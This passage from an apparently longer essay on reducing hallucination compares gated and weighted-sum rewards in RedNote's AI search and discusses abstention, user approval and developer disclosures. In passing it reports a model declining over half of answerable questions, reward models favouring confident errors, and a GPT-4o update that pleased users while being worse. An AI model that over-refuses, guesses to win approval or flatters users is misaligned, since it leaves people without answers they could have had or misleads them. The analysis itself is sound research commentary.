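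The guide also suggests training in stages, first for safety and then for helpfulness. If the first stage trains for factual accuracy instead, the second could undo it, as preference training seems to have partly done with InstructGPT.

### A comparison in a real product

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, compared a gate with a weighted sum for the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. The model reads posts and web pages and writes an answer. The reward separates basic requirements, such as factual grounding and correct formatting, from qualities that users like, such as a rich answer that puts the main point first. With $s_1,\dots,s_m$ as the scores for the basic requirements and $U$ as the weighted average of the others, the reward is

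$$R = U\cdot\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

The small constant $\delta = 0.01$ keeps training stable when a score is near zero, but it also prevents the gate from closing completely, and the gate stays further open when there are more requirements. With three requirements, a reply that fails one completely and meets the others keeps 21% of its reward. With six, it keeps 46%, so a very appealing hallucination could still score higher than a dull but accurate answer.

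| Training | Factual score | Use of evidence | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.918 | 0.581 | 0.794 |
| Weighted sum | 0.971 | 0.586 | 0.860 |
| Gate | 0.984 | 0.709 | 0.910 |

The gate did better on all three measures, with the largest difference in how the model handled unreliable or irrelevant evidence. The weighted sum beat supervised fine-tuning on every group of measures Wu and colleagues report, so their final scores don't support their claim that it improved user-facing qualities at the expense of the basic requirements. The weighted sum improved less than the gate on every group except basic answer quality, where it scored slightly higher (0.991 against 0.988).

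The scores also come from the reward system that trained the models, so they favour whichever model fits that system best. Human experts gave some independent support when they compared replies to 1,000 search queries and preferred the gated model to the baselines overall. There is less evidence for a constraint on factual accuracy. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model on one objective while keeping others above a minimum. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, with a small model, two versions of this approach scored 0.46 and 0.42 for avoiding hallucination, compared with 0.34 to 0.40 for four other methods. Most of these gaps are about as large as the reported uncertainty.

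### Whether approval belongs in the reward

The best argument for keeping some form of approval is that a fact check doesn't measure relevance, tone or length. Without the judge's vote, for instance, Meta's model padded its replies with true statements that had little to do with the question.

The argument against including approval in the reward is that it affects whether the model answers at all, as well as which good answer it gives. Nahar and colleagues' participants preferred a hallucination to an abstention, and Fein and colleagues' reward models scored confident errors above hedged ones. Even a small weight on such a signal makes the model more likely to guess. Approval may also be less necessary than Meta's results suggest, since Binary RAR nearly maintained its win rate without a preference term.

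A reasonable compromise would be to use preference scores only to compare answers with other answers. The developer would give abstentions a fixed score, set with the threshold rule according to how harmful a wrong answer would be. Users' dislike of "I don't know" would then not directly affect how often the model says it, though their ratings could still improve how it says it. None of these experiments tests this design. The wording of abstentions also needs care. One of AVA's users suggested replacing "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this", which sounds friendlier but may suggest that an answer is coming.

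### What developers disclose

RedNote's search feature, which has more than 150 million page views a day, is an unusually well-documented case of a deployed product trained with factual checks in its reward. Wu and colleagues give the reward formula, name the judge model, and report that 16 of their 18 groups of GPUs ran the reward system.

*Why language models hallucinate*, a post from OpenAI, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By the same calculation as before, the newer model scores higher if an abstention is worth more than about 4% of a correct answer. The post does not explain which change in training produced the difference. It could be a factual reward, different demonstrations or something else.

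A released model can also abstain too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a *HalluLens* result in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on one test, counting only the questions it attempted, but declined 56.77% of the questions that had an answer. Hallucination rates that count only attempted questions are therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

### Does abstention cost a company its users?

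A chatbot that often says "I don't know" may lose users to one that always answers. If so, a company that trains its model to abstain would pay for an improvement that its customers see as a defect. The satisfaction ratings and the AVA user who would switch to Google support this argument. But OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that a product can please the people who try it and still be worse.

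It is much less certain that disappointing replies drive customers away. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, abstentions did not significantly lower the overall rating, which included people's intention to use the system again. However, people gave these ratings after a single session of about 17 minutes, and intentions are a weak guide to what people will do when they can easily switch to a competitor. Han and colleagues found a link between Love reactions and return visits, but it doesn't concern abstention.

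RedNote's live test comes closest to commercial evidence. Wu and colleagues gave each version of the model 10% of the traffic. Compared with the fine-tuned model already in use, the gated model raised the rate at which people read and used the answers by 1.03% and reduced repeat searches by 2.81%. A reward with strict factual requirements can therefore coexist with higher user engagement. But the training also made answers more concise and useful, and the live comparison didn't include the weighted-sum model, so the factual gate may not have caused the gain. The model also worked from search results, so it had less need to abstain than a chatbot that answers from memory.

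A company could test the commercial argument by randomly assigning users to models with different abstention thresholds and recording who returns after several months. The test needs to run that long because "I don't know" disappoints users immediately, but they may not discover that an answer was wrong until long after they gave it a good rating.
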